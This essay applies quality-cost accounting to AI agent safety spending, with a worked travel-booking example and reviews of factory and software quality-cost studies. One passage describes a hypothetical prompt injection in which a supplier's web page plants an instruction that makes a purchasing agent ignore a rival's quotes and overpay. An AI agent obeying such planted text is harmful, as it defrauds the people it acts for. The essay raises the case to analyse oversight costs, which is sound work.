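# Do Firms Underinvest in AI Agent Safety, and Why?

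## What underinvestment means and who pays when an AI agent fails

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by acting in software or in the world, not only by producing text. Companies use agents to book travel, buy supplies, write code and deal with customers. Safety spending is the money and staff time a company puts into preventing or catching harmful errors by its agents. A company underinvests when this spending is too low, either for its own good or for the good of everyone the errors affect. A budget that is adequate by one of these standards can be far too low by the other.

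### Agents and the parties around them

Definitions of an agent vary. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is a survey of the research with guidance from over 100 experts. Its definition stresses the use of tools and the pursuit of goals with little or no human oversight. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition to choose which products to catalogue. A product must independently make at least three tool calls (uses of an outside program, such as a search engine or a payment form), work from a general goal without step-by-step instructions, have write access to a computer, and handle incomplete instructions. The index lists thirty products and excludes companies' internal agents and agents for a single field. A travel company's own booking agent would therefore not appear there, though it fits the broader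 definition.

Agents pose a separate problem from chatbots because they have write access. Bengio and colleagues list failures including an AI system that cited nonexistent reduced fares for bereaved passengers. A passenger still had to read that and buy a ticket before losing any money, whereas an agent with the same fault could have bought the ticket itself. They also list an agent that passed a user's private image to an outside tool, where the harm was done before anyone could step in.

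Some of these errors come from the instructions and would occur even if the software worked perfectly. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, compare the problem to incomplete contracts in economics. Just as no employment contract covers every situation, no set of training rewards or customer preferences covers everything a person wants. A traveller who asks for the cheapest flight to Lisbon on Friday may not think to rule out a nine-hour layover. Better design and testing make such errors rarer but probably will not eliminate them, and the right number of errors for a company to tolerate is usually above zero.

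Four parties can bear the loss when an agent fails. The developer trains the underlying AI model and sells access to it. The deployer uses an agent in its own business or offers it to its customers. The customer asks for the task or has it done on their behalf. A bystander, such as the owner of a website that an agent hacks, has no dealings with the other three but can still lose. Bengio and colleagues use "developer" more widely, for any organisation that designs, builds or adapts AI systems, which would include a travel company that connects a bought-in model to its booking software. The narrower sense is more useful for tracing who pays. One firm can hold two roles, as Anthropic does by training the Claude models and offering Claude Code, an agent that runs on them.

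The deployer has the most direct control over day-to-day errors because it chooses what the agent may access, which tasks it gets and whether a person checks the result. Governments have begun to advise deployers on these choices. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), an announcement from Singapore's digital ministry, presents guidance on technical and non-technical measures for organisations that deploy agents.

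The deployer mostly cannot repair the model. Nearly all of the 30 products that Staufer and colleagues examined run on GPT, Claude or Gemini, so a fault in one of these model families could appear at many deployers in the same week. Bengio and colleagues raise this possibility for agents that share a base model, but add that evidence of it in deployed systems is still limited.

### How much work an agent can now take on

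METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, publishes the best-known measure of how long a task an agent can complete, which it calls the time horizon. In May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its running list of results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and warned that its tasks give unreliable measurements above 16 hours, or two full working days for a skilled person. The timing of the warning suggests that the best agents had come close to that limit. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities of public models that matter for AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

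To calculate an agent's time horizon, METR estimates how long a skilled person needs for each task, usually by paying people to do it, then fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to that human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%, so it measures task difficulty, not how long the agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. If a deployer had a reviewer redo the agent's work from scratch, the reviewer would therefore need far longer than the agent took.

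The number is a poor guide to how often a booking agent goes wrong. METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they are cleaner than most paid work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. A 50% success rate would also be far too low for a travel company, whose customers would expect something like 99%. METR does not publish a horizon at that level because measuring it would take many more tasks, and very short ones.

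Whether an agent fails consistently on the same tasks also matters for safety spending, and average success rates don't show this. METR tested GPT-5, a 2025 model with a horizon of a little over two hours, on tasks near that length. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If booking errors are similarly concentrated in certain tasks, a deployer could find many of them by testing before release, whereas random errors are harder to catch.

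Judgments about what agents can do go out of date quickly. As recently as February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that agents could not yet plan and book a trip. Agents' time horizons have grown exponentially, and METR has seen no sign that the growth is slowing.

### A travel company with a booking agent

A hypothetical online travel company has a booking agent that handles 1,000,000 tasks a year. With no safety spending, 1% of the tasks go wrong, which makes 10,000 errors. Each error costs the company $40 and costs outsiders (customers and bystanders combined) another $60. The yearly loss is $400,000 for the company and $1,000,000 in total. All of these figures are invented for illustration.

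Suppose an agent books a hotel for the wrong week. The company refunds a fee, pays an employee to fix the booking, and may lose the customer's business next year. All of this counts toward the company's $40 in external failure costs. The customer also loses a day on the phone and pays more for a last-minute room, and the hotel holds a room for a guest who never comes. These losses to others from the agent's error are externalized harm if the company never pays for them.

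The split between the company's $40 and the outsiders' $60 depends on how much the company compensates them. If it refunded $30 more per error, its cost would rise to $70, the outsiders' loss would fall to $30, and the total would still be $100. Compensation shifts the loss, and it prevents errors only if the higher cost leads the company to spend more on safety.

*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026), a theoretical paper about firms that deploy AI and risk security breaches, expresses this as a formula. If a breach has probability p and costs the firm L, the firm expects to lose p·L, while society as a whole, including the firm, expects to lose (1 + e)·p·L, where e is the outside loss per dollar of the firm's own loss. For the travel company, e is 60/40, or 1.5, so on each task the company expects to lose 40 cents and society expects to lose one dollar.

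Discussions of safety budgets tend to overlook how widely a firm deploys AI. In the same paper's model, a firm that ignores losses to others deploys AI at least as widely as would be best for society, and sometimes more widely. The travel company could reduce its errors without buying new controls by leaving complicated trips to human staff. The same decision can therefore be described as spending too little on safety or deploying AI too widely.

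Some externalized harm is so spread out that no victim would notice it. Hadfield and Koh describe how agents that shop for people could distort prices across a market. Prices are unaffected if each buyer is small and the agents' mistakes are independent and average out. But if many agents lean towards the same marketplace, prices stop reflecting what people want, and even buyers who never used an agent pay the wrong price. This harm is a theoretical possibility, and nobody would ask the travel company to compensate them for it.

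### Private and social underinvestment

The private optimum is the level of safety spending that minimizes the firm's own total cost, which is that spending plus its own losses from errors. The social optimum is the level that minimizes total cost to everyone, including externalized harm. Spending below the private optimum is private underinvestment, a mistake by the firm's own standard. Spending below the social optimum is social underinvestment, which can persist year after year even if the firm is rational.

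Suppose the travel company could add a screen on which customers confirm names and dates before the agent pays. The screen would cost $50,000 a year and prevent 2,000 errors, or $25 per error. Preventing those errors would save the company itself $80,000 a year. Leaving the screen out would therefore make the company $30,000 a year worse off, which would hurt its shareholders as well as its customers.

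Suppose the screen is in place and the company considers paying staff to check complicated itineraries. The checks would cost $140,000 and prevent another 2,000 errors, at $70 per error. The company would again save $80,000, leaving it $60,000 worse off. Outsiders would save $120,000. The checks would therefore produce a combined net gain of $60,000, but the company has a sound business reason to refuse them.

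The two cases need different solutions. A company that skips the confirmation screen probably does not know what its errors cost. Its accounts might show $15 in refunds per error but miss $25 in staff time and lost repeat business, so spending $25 to prevent each error looks like a waste. Better records, or a manager whose job is to look at the whole cost, would fix that. No court or regulator needs to act, because the company gains from correcting the mistake.

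Better records would not give the company a financial reason to check itineraries. Even if it knew exactly that an error costs outsiders $60, it would still lose money by preventing the error. Its decision changes when its own costs change, for example when a court makes it compensate victims, customers leave, or a government subsidises the checks. Once an error costs the company more than $70, the checks save it money. A legal duty to check itineraries also works through the company's costs, because a profit-seeking company complies only to the extent that breaking the law is expensive. Owners who value outsiders' welfare in itself can still pay for the checks out of profit.

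Using the remedy for one problem on the other wastes effort. Information campaigns will achieve little at a company that already knows its costs, and liability may achieve less than expected at a company with bad accounts. The company that notices $15 of its $40 loss sees three-eighths of the cost. If a court made it pay the full $100 and it still noticed only three-eighths, it would act as though an error cost $37.50, which is less than the $40 it was originally losing. That company needs both better information about its costs and liability for the full amount.

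### What would count as evidence

A firm underinvests in safety if spending one more dollar on it would save more than a dollar. The underinvestment is private if the firm itself would save that much, and social if the firm and outsiders together would.

Let s be yearly safety spending, N the number of tasks, and p(s) the share of tasks that go wrong at that level of spending. The travel company's own total cost is s + 40·N·p(s), and the total cost to everyone is s + 100·N·p(s). The company lowers its own total by preventing any error that costs less than $40 to prevent, but preventing any error that costs less than $100 to prevent would lower the total for everyone. In practice, companies buy whole controls, so the "next dollar" means the next control on the list.

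A low budget does not meet this test. If the cheapest control available cost $120 per prevented error, the travel company would be right to spend nothing, by its own standard and by society's. A large budget does not rule out underinvestment, since a company can spend heavily on controls that catch almost nothing and skip a cheap one that works. Repeated failures are not proof of underinvestment either, because some errors cost more to prevent than to suffer. Even a high return on past spending does not show that a company should spend more. A programme that has saved three dollars for every dollar spent may have used up the easy gains, and the next dollar may save only twenty cents.

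A firm's silence about safety is also weak evidence that it underinvests. Staufer and colleagues found that most developers of agents publish little about safety, but a firm may spend well on safety without disclosing it.

The meaning of "underinvest" also depends on the benchmark a study uses. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider of a language model and several competing firms that build on it. It compares their safety investment with the level that would maximise the industry's profit and the level that would maximise market welfare. Competition generally pushes the firms that build on the model to invest more than the industry-profit level. The provider may invest too little by either benchmark, because others collect part of the gain from its safety work. Neither benchmark is the private optimum of a single firm, so a provider that underinvests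 in this sense may still be maximising its own profit.

Many claims of social underinvestment rest on reasoning about incentives. Bengio and colleagues argue that firms have less reason to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that many AI harms fall on third parties. This reasoning is sound, but it shows only that firms will tend to invest too little. Showing that a particular firm does so would require knowing the price of an additional safety control, the number of errors it would prevent, and the cost of those errors to the firm and everyone else.

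The outsiders' losses are the hardest of these to measure, but a rough figure can be enough. The itinerary checks cost $70 per prevented error and save the company $40, so leaving them out is social underinvestment if outsiders lose more than $30 per error. An investigator would not have to establish that they lose $60.

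## Prevention, appraisal and failure costs of an AI agent

A company can compare the cost of a safety control with the errors it prevents only if it records both. Manufacturers have had a method for this since the 1950s, called the prevention-appraisal-failure model. They sort a company's spending on quality and its losses from defects into four categories, then look for the level of spending that minimizes the total. For a company that runs an AI agent, that level is the private optimum.

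### Four categories of cost

Armand Feigenbaum, who managed worldwide manufacturing and quality control at General Electric, divided quality costs into prevention, appraisal and failure costs in a 1956 article in the *Harvard Business Review*. The American Society for Quality credits him with the first text to divide them this way. Prevention costs are what a company spends to keep defects from arising, for example on careful design or staff training. Appraisal costs are what it spends to find defects by inspection and testing. Internal failure costs arise when the company catches a defect before delivery and has to scrap or redo the work. External failure costs arise when a defect reaches a customer, who may return the product or sue.

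Before this, managers mostly assumed that better quality meant higher costs. Their accounts gave them little reason to doubt this, because inspectors' wages and warranty claims were recorded separately. A company that adds them up can see whether spending more on prevention would save a larger sum on inspection and failures. It often would, since companies tend to respond to defects by hiring more inspectors. Inspectors miss some defects and don't fix the causes, so the company keeps paying for both inspection and failures.

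### The classical curve and the zero-defect curve

Joseph Juran, the editor of a standard handbook on quality control, drew these costs as curves. *Goal of Quality Cost System* (Keller and Pyzdek, 2013) describes two versions from the handbook's 1988 edition. In the classical version, failure costs fall as quality approaches perfection, while prevention and appraisal costs rise. The total is high at both ends and lowest in between, so a company that pushes quality past that point spends more on prevention and appraisal than it saves on failures.

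Juran acknowledged that this is often wrong. A well-built stamping die can produce millions of parts with virtually no errors, and once the company owns the die, perfection costs almost nothing extra. On his newer curve, total cost can therefore be lowest at zero defects.

Another objection is that the curves move. In *Cost of Quality Revisited*, Godfrey recalls that he, Bruce Hoadley and others at Bell Laboratories found many cases in which changing the process shifted the optimum dramatically. A factory that used statistical methods to control quality on the production line could drop much of its expensive final inspection and still produce better goods. Godfrey, who headed the Juran Institute, reports that many people in the field then asked whether companies should try to change the curves instead of looking for the minimum.

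*The dynamics of quality costs in continuous improvement (2008)* describes the dispute as "higher quality-higher cost" against "higher quality-lower cost". According to *Is quality still free?*, measured costs in modern manufacturing fit the second view better. Burgess (1996), in *Modelling quality‐cost dynamics*, reconciled the two views by simulating how the four costs develop over time. The classical trade-off can hold over a limited period, because the company pays for prevention now and saves money later. Over an unlimited period the zero-defect view holds, because removing the cause of a defect saves money every year afterwards.

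Suppose the travel company could pay $90,000 once to rebuild how its agent reads dates, and that this would prevent 1,000 errors a year. At $40 per error, the company would save $40,000 a year. It would lose $10,000 on the project over two years but gain $30,000 over three. Two managers who accept the same estimates would therefore disagree about the project if one had a two-year budget and the other a three-year budget.

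Both curves are useful for agents, but for different errors. An agent with no access to the refund system cannot issue a wrong refund. If the company never needed the agent to handle refunds, withholding access costs almost nothing and prevents the error completely, much like the stamping die. Permission settings cannot stop an agent from misunderstanding what a customer meant by "a quiet hotel". More testing and better instructions will make that error rarer, but each further reduction will cost more, as in the classical case.

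### What goes into each category for an agent

The table sorts the main costs of running an agent safely. The sandbox in the first row is an isolated environment where the agent can work without touching live systems.

| Category | Items for an AI agent | At the travel company |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Narrow permissions, sandboxing, spending caps, clearer instructions, staff training | The agent cannot pay more than $2,000 without a new authorisation |
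| Appraisal | Tests before release, monitoring of logs, human review | Staff run 5,000 old requests through each new version |
| Internal failure | Rollbacks, rework and investigations after errors caught in-house | An employee spots a wrong date before payment and redoes the booking |
| External failure | Refunds, claims, legal costs, lost customers | The company refunds a hotel stay booked for the wrong week |

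The four cost categories have been applied outside manufacturing before, in computer security. For *Cybersecurity Cost of Quality*, Radziwill and Benton (2017) took the 98 security activities listed in a framework by NIST, the US standards agency, such as keeping an inventory of devices, and each independently assigned them to the four categories. Their agreement was 0.64 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They had to settle 23 activities by discussion, 16 of them at length.

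By convention, 0.64 counts as substantial agreement. But these two people had designed the exercise together, so accountants at two different companies would probably agree less.

Some activities are hard to classify because they combine two kinds of work. For example, making backups is prevention and testing whether they can be restored is appraisal, so Radziwill and Benton recommend recording them separately. A sandbox is a prevention cost if the agent always works inside it, but an appraisal cost if the company uses it only to try out new versions.

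Other activities were hard to place because the work is the same whether a failure is internal or external. Radziwill and Benton separated the two by asking how likely news of a breach was to reach outsiders. That test would work badly for agents. A customer whose agent overlooks a cheaper flight has lost money, but even the customer may never find out. A safer test is whether the error itself reached an outsider. Rolling back a wrong booking is then an internal failure cost if the company cancels it before it takes effect, and an external one if the customer is already at the airport.

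For costs that fall in both categories, *A Literature Survey of the Quality Economics of Defect-Detection Techniques* (Wagner, 2006) separates the cost of removing a software fault from "effect" costs such as compensation. The company pays the removal cost wherever the fault turns up, but only external failures cause effect costs. For the travel company, correcting the agent's instructions would be a removal cost and the hotel refund an effect cost. Recording them separately would show how much the company saves by catching a fault early.

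### When a person approves each action

Suppose an employee must approve every booking before the agent pays. The employee's time is an appraisal cost, and redoing the booking if the agent picked the wrong week is an internal failure cost. Approval keeps errors away from customers, but it is not prevention, because the agent has already made the error when the employee finds it. A factory's final inspection is also appraisal in the model, because it finds defects that already exist.

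The employee's time is harder to classify if they also compare hotels and choose one, because part of that time is ordinary work the company would pay for anyway. If the company instead asks customers to approve their own bookings on a confirmation screen, most of the appraisal cost no longer appears in its accounts. If each approval takes 15 seconds, customers would spend about 4,200 unpaid hours a year checking the agent's work on 1,000,000 tasks.

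A company can also pay reviewers to approve an agent's work and get very little checking. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) says that properly checking a code change means reading every changed branch, working out what the code should do and running the tests, which takes far more effort than clicking "approve". It also cites research in which people checked AI output more carefully when checking took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more salient. The company's payroll would show the same hours for a reviewer who read each booking and one who approved them without reading.

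Coding agents show how large these costs can be. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) cites figures showing that a developer at Google spends about 60 minutes of active work on an average code change between sending it for review and submitting it. Bhati proposes a ratio called the verification tax, which is the cost of automated tests, review, security analysis and rework divided by the cost of generating the code. The numerator combines what Feigenbaum calls appraisal and failure costs, so the ratio can rise because a company checks more carefully or because its agents write worse code. Bhati acknowledges that a high ratio needs diagnosis, and warns that a low one can mean that reviewers approve changes without reading them.

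Having people approve every booking would cost the travel company more than it could save. At two minutes per booking and $30 an hour, each review costs $1, which adds up to $1,000,000 a year. Even reviewers who caught every error could save the company only $400,000.

The company could instead send only some bookings to a person. *The Stochastic Gap* (2026) gives a formula that adds up the cost of this, with a small amount for each decision the agent makes alone, a larger amount for each decision passed to a person, and a penalty for each error the agent makes alone. Suppose each booking is one decision, which costs 1 cent if the agent makes it and $1 if a person does. If the person catches every error, the extra 99 cents is worth spending when it is less than the chance of an error times $40, which means a chance above about 2.5%. The average booking goes wrong 1% of the time, so the company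 should review only bookings that are at least two and a half times as risky as the average, and it would first need a way to identify them.

Agents also repeat their errors, which clerks usually don't. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a purchasing agent that reads a supplier's web page containing a planted instruction to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent overpays by 20% on forty orders before the monthly review, whereas a clerk who misread the page would have made one bad order.

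Their model includes this in the cost of running an agent. If a is the share of actions that nobody reviews, c the cost of a review, h the expected harm from an unreviewed action and β how strongly errors spread, the cost per action is c·(1 − a) + h·a·(1 + β·a). Without spreading (β = 0), the company should review everything if h is above c and nothing if h is below c. With β = 1.5, it should leave 78% of actions unreviewed if h is about 30% of c, but only 8% if h is 80% of c. The best amount of review is very sensitive to h and β, and Darapaneni and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has estimated either for a real deployment. Their formula also treats all actions as equally risky, so a company that can pick out its risky bookings should do better than these figures suggest.

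### The travel company's private optimum

The model's main use is to find the budget with the lowest total cost. The confirmation screen and the itinerary checks described earlier were separate controls with separate prices. For the whole budget it is easier to use a smooth curve on which each extra dollar prevents fewer errors than the one before. Let z be yearly safety spending in dollars, covering prevention and appraisal together, and let the company's own yearly loss from errors be

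L(z) = 400,000 / (1 + z/100,000).

With no spending, the loss is $400,000, as before. The first $100,000 of spending halves the loss, and the next $200,000 halves it again. This relationship between spending and loss is invented, like the other figures. It also assumes that errors caught inside the company cost nothing to fix, so all the failure costs here are external.

The company's total cost is C(z) = z + L(z). At the minimum, one more dollar of spending saves exactly one dollar of losses, so the derivative of C is zero:

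1 − 4 / (1 + z/100,000)² = 0.

This gives 1 + z/100,000 = 2, so z = $100,000. Failure costs are then $200,000 and the total is $300,000. This total is a minimum because each additional dollar of z saves less than the one before.

| Safety spending | Errors per year | Failure costs | Company's total cost | Saved by the next dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 10,000 | $400,000 | $400,000 | $4.00 |
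| $50,000 | 6,667 | $266,667 | $316,667 | $1.78 |
| $100,000 | 5,000 | $200,000 | $300,000 | $1.00 |
| $150,000 | 4,000 | $160,000 | $310,000 | $0.64 |
| $300,000 | 2,500 | $100,000 | $400,000 | $0.25 |

A company that spends nothing and one that spends $300,000 have the same total cost, so the two budgets are equally bad for shareholders, although the first company makes four times as many errors. The private optimum still leaves 5,000 errors a year, because preventing one more would cost slightly more than the $40 it saves.

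The total cost changes little near its minimum. A company that spends half the optimal amount loses only about $17,000 a year, which a manager could easily fail to notice. Private underinvestment of that size could last for years because the company would gain little from finding it.

Godfrey's point about moving the curve also applies here. Suppose a better testing tool makes each safety dollar twice as effective, so that the 100,000 in the formula becomes 50,000. Optimal safety spending falls to about $91,000, errors fall to about 3,500 and the total cost falls to about $233,000. The company would spend less on safety and still have fewer errors, so a shrinking budget alone is not a sign of underinvestment.

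### Limits of the model for agents

The calculation requires clearly separating safety spending from other spending, and no accounting standard defines how to do this for agents. Godfrey reports a warning from the German quality expert Walter Massing that nearly all of a company's costs could be counted as prevention, because companies do so many things partly to avoid failures, from market research to choosing suppliers. A travel company that pays extra for a more reliable AI model has the same problem, because the better model also increases sales. *Issues in modeling, monitoring and managing quality costs* mentions the view that no single model of quality costs can be correct, because the costs change over time and differ between firms. Comparing two companies' safety budgets is therefore risky, since one may count the better AI model as safety spending and the other may not.

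Massing advised concentrating on failure costs and justifying prevention one problem at a time. Godfrey describes a rougher method from Bell Laboratories, where staff walked along the production line, estimated the actual cost of production, and subtracted what it would have cost if nothing had gone wrong. The travel company could likewise take the actual cost of a year of bookings and subtract an estimate of what they would have cost if every one had been right the first time. Neither method requires the company to decide what counts as prevention.

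Failure costs can also be undercounted. Wagner's model leaves out sales lost through a bad reputation, though he notes that they could be included. If the travel company's accounts show only $15 of the $40 it loses per error, its apparent loss at zero spending is $150,000 instead of $400,000. The same calculation then makes a budget of about $22,000 appear optimal. With that budget, the company would cut its safety spending by more than three-quarters, and its true total cost would be about $349,000, or $49,000 more than necessary.

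Factories can often assume that next month's defects will resemble last month's, but Bhati expects companies to keep swapping models and upgrading tools. Bhati treats it as an open research question how evidence of reliability can remain valid after these changes. An annual budget could therefore be badly wrong within months. The travel company's optimal spending would drop from $100,000 to about $41,000 if a model update halved its error rate at every level of spending, and would rise to about $183,000 if the update doubled it.

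Updates also change which controls are worth buying. Test results for the old model are weak evidence about the new one, so the company has to pay to test again, whereas a spending cap works whichever model the agent uses. The $90,000 project to rebuild how the agent reads dates needs more than two years to pay for itself, so the company should not start it if a new model will make it obsolete after one. Frequent updates shorten the time horizon that Burgess's argument depends on, which makes the classical curve more relevant to agents than it now is to factories.

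Average costs are a poor guide when a few errors are enormous. Suppose the travel company also has a 1% chance each year that its agent will leak the whole customer database, which would cost the company $5 million. This adds $50,000 to its expected yearly loss. But the company has about a 90% chance of going ten years without a leak, so its records will most likely show no such cost. A control that halved the risk for $20,000 a year would save $25,000 a year on average, but in almost every year it would look like a waste of money. The company has to estimate such losses from accidents elsewhere or from deliberate attempts to make the agent fail, because it cannot calculate them from its own accounts.

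Even perfect accounts of all four categories would leave out externalized harm, since the company never pays for it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models competing deployers that each weigh the cost of verifying their agents' work against the liability they face. As that liability approaches zero, spending on verification falls towards the lowest feasible level. The paper counts reputational damage as part of this liability, so the travel company, which loses $40 per error, is not close to that extreme. But when it spends its private optimum of $100,000, its 5,000 remaining errors still cost outsiders $300,000 a year.

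## What studies of quality spending found in factories and software firms

The travel company could calculate its private optimum because it knew exactly how its losses fell as its spending rose. Real companies have to work this out from their own records, which they may not have. Since the 1990s, researchers have used such records from manufacturers and software firms to test whether better quality costs money or saves it. If a company could lower its total cost by spending more on quality, it is underinvesting, because its spending is below its private optimum.

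Philip Crosby, a quality consultant, gave one side of the debate its slogan with his 1979 book *Quality Is Free*. In *The Life Cycle Effects of Software Process Improvement*, Harter, Slaughter and Krishnan (1998) summarize the reasoning that a company that spends more on preventing defects saves even more on rework. They also describe managers who would rather deliver software with faults than late, since they can fix it afterwards. An obvious objection to Crosby is that a company that could save money this way already has every reason to do so.

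### Paper mills and engineering plants

Carr and Ponemon (1994) studied 47 pulp and paper mills over four years. According to a summary by Sisto (2003), spending on prevention and appraisal reduced the mills' external failure costs, and the effect was strongest at mills with poor quality. The spending had no statistically significant association with internal failure costs.

Inspection could explain this difference. An inspector who finds a bad roll of paper spares the mill a customer complaint, but the mill still has to scrap the roll. The weak effect at the better mills fits the classical curve, on which each dollar prevents fewer defects than the one before. If any mills were underinvesting, they were probably the ones with poor quality. But spending can have a statistically significant effect and still save only thirty cents per dollar, so this result alone doesn't show that those mills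 should have spent more.

Ittner (1996), in *Exploratory evidence on the behavior of quality costs*, examined 49 manufacturing units of 21 companies, using annual figures for the whole group and quarterly figures for individual plants. Most units kept reducing their failure costs while holding steady or cutting their reported spending on prevention and appraisal. Ittner relates this to models of learning, in which a company first establishes an effective quality program and then gets lower failure costs for years with little or no increase in spending. If this is what happened, the improvement was cheap but not free, because the program itself took money to establish, possibly before the first year in the records.

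Plewa, Kaiser and Hartmann studied a larger sample in *Long-run quality performance dynamics and quality cost changes*. It contains 204 pairs of annual figures, three years apart, from plants of German, Austrian and Swiss companies that make machinery, vehicles and electrical equipment. The table gives each cost in the later year and its average change over the three years.

| Cost | Average share of sales | Average change, in percentage points |
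|---|---|---|
| Prevention | 0.5% | about 0 |
| Appraisal | 0.9% | −0.06 |
| Internal failure | 0.6% | −0.22 |
| External failure | 0.6% | −0.12 |
| Total | 2.6% | −0.40 |

A plant with the sample's average sales of €165 million would save about €660,000 a year from a change of this size. Among the plants that reported defect rates, the median plant cut its rate by about 40%. Plants that reduced their failure costs also tended to reduce their spending on prevention and appraisal, by 0.43% of sales for each 1% of sales cut from failure costs. Plewa and colleagues regard this as powerful evidence that quality is free.

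This evidence is weaker than it looks because every cost was measured as a share of sales, and sales were growing fast. If a plant's sales rise by 30% and its quality costs stay the same in euros, its failure costs and its prevention and appraisal costs both fall by 23% as a share of sales. The two shares move together even though nothing about quality has changed.

Their estimates in euros, however, imply that prevention and appraisal spending rose by about 42% at the average plant over the three years, while failure costs rose by about 28% and sales by 46%. A few very fast-growing plants pull these averages up. Still, many of the plants evidently spent more on quality in absolute terms, so their lower failure rates were not free.

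Size alone probably explains part of the result. A test bench costs the same whether a plant uses it for a thousand parts or two thousand, and Plewa and colleagues found that quality costs rose only 0.41% for each 1% increase in sales. Sturm, Kaiser and Hartmann (2019), in *Long-run dynamics between cost of quality and quality performance*, also found that quality costs grow less than half as fast as sales. Two of these three researchers also worked on the Plewa study, and the samples are similar in size, so this is probably not independent confirmation.

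### Software firms

Software is closer to AI agents than paper is, but researchers know less about what software quality costs. *A systematic literature review of software quality cost research* (Karg, Grottke and Beckhaus, 2011) searched 60 computing journals and found 87 articles on the subject from three decades. Only 31 of the articles tested their findings on real cases, and only one covered more than one company. Prevention received the least attention, with 24 articles compared with 63 on appraisal.

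Karg and colleagues suggest a reason for this neglect. A company can easily assign the cost of testing to the product tested, but training and a better development process benefit many products over several years, so their costs are harder to assign. Deployers will have the same trouble assigning the cost of a permission system that serves ten different agents. Eleven of the articles covered prevention, appraisal and failure costs across a whole company, and only one of these, *Evaluating the cost of software quality* (Slaughter, Harter and Krishnan, 1998), provided empirical data.

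The same three researchers published detailed results from one division of an information technology firm with revenue of about $1 billion a year. The division wrote 3.5 million lines of code between 1984 and 1996 and worked hard to improve its methods. Harter and colleagues compared 30 of its software products and found that a 1% increase in quality went with 0.61% less development effort and a 0.45% shorter development time. On a product that took 10,000 hours to develop, 1% better quality would save 61 hours, mostly because developers would have less to redo.

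This figure leaves out the cost of achieving the better quality. Harter, Krishnan and Slaughter (2000) included it in *Effects of Process Maturity on Quality, Cycle Time, and Effort*. They measured how disciplined the development process was on a standard scale, the Capability Maturity Model. They found that a more disciplined process itself required extra effort, but the resulting quality improvement saved even more. The net effect was less work and faster delivery, as Crosby would have predicted.

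But each new initiative at the firm improved quality by less than the previous one, so a company that has already made the obvious improvements should expect returns below these averages.

In the 1998 paper, products did better in the customer's tests mainly because developers had left fewer defects in them earlier on. Harter and colleagues conclude that a company cannot add quality to a product by testing it. Likewise, a travel company that only adds tests will find more of its agent's errors, but it has to change the agent's instructions or permissions to get rid of them.

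Better quality also reduced costs in seven of nine support activities, with large savings in management, quality assurance and computer operations. Senior managers, whose time is expensive, had been spending it on errors. The savings in support activities exceeded those in development, so a head of development who looked only at the development budget would have seen less than half of the benefit and might reasonably have turned down a project that was good for the firm.

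### Few firms measure, and fewer use the measurements

Schiffauerova and Thomson (2006), in *A review of research on cost of quality models and best practices*, found that most quality management programs do not track quality costs, and that companies which do track them succeed in reducing them. The second finding may be too favorable, since companies that tracked these costs but failed to reduce them have little reason to publish their results.

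Later surveys suggest the same. *How much did quality assurance save your company last year?* reports that 60% of the 1,665 people surveyed by the American Society for Quality and a partner organization did not know or did not measure the financial impact of quality. Some of them may work for companies where another department measures it. In a survey of 210 quality managers in the United States and Canada, only 35% used a comprehensive model of quality costs, and 58% thought their company was failing to count at least a quarter of its true quality costs. Lumafield, which commissioned that survey, sells inspection equipment and so benefits if manufacturers worry about quality.

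The best evidence on what happens when a company starts measuring quality comes from a randomized trial reported in *Does Management Matter?* (Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, 2011). Large textile firms near Mumbai received free consulting. Consultants spent a month diagnosing problems at 20 plants, then spent four more months at 14 of them, chosen at random, helping managers adopt practices such as daily reviews of defects, regular machine maintenance and orderly storage of yarn.

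Before the trial, 93% of those 14 plants already recorded defects, but only 29% monitored the records daily or by type of defect, and none had a standard procedure for acting on them. A faulty loom could keep spoiling cloth for weeks. *Impact of Management Consulting on Firm Productivity in India*, a summary by the research nonprofit Innovations for Poverty Action, reports that checking and mending cloth occupied 19% of the workforce.

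Bloom and colleagues found that the four months of help cut defects by about a third compared with the control plants. IPA puts the reduction at roughly half and the gain in profit at about $325,000 per plant per year. The same consulting would have cost the firms around $250,000 at commercial rates, so it would have paid for itself in about nine months. An earlier estimate put the profit gain at $228,000, in which case it would have taken about thirteen months.

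Both profit figures are estimates based on the improvements in production, because the owners would not show their internal accounts. They also include gains from higher output and smaller yarn stocks, so the return on quality control alone is unknown. The owners copied the new practices to other plants that the consultants had not helped, which is more persuasive evidence than the estimates.

Profit-seeking companies can fail to make improvements that would raise their profits. Many owners did not know that some of the practices existed, or believed that their quality was fine because it matched that of other local firms. When the researchers offered 66 firms the free consulting, only 17 accepted, and a common reason for refusing was that the firm did not think it needed help. These firms had several hundred workers and decades of experience, and they were underinvesting by their own standard.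 It is less clear how often this happens at better-managed companies. In an earlier survey of management practices, the average Indian manufacturer scored 2.69 out of 5, compared with 3.33 for the average American one.

### Do falling failure costs prove underinvestment?

The trial had a control group. The studies of company records did not, and the pattern that Ittner found has several explanations besides underinvestment.

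One explanation is better technology. The testing tool that made the travel company's safety dollars twice as effective reduced both its optimal spending and its failure costs. The company spent the privately optimal amount both before and after it got the tool, but an outsider who saw only its accounts would conclude that quality was free and might suspect that the company had been wasting money before.

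Companies may also have paid for quality in ways that their quality accounts missed. Plewa and colleagues used data from a questionnaire run by other people, which listed training, audits and root-cause analysis as prevention. The list did not include buying a new machine that makes fewer bad parts, although that could easily cost more than all the listed items together. The machine's price would be recorded under equipment, while the savings would appear as lower failure costs.

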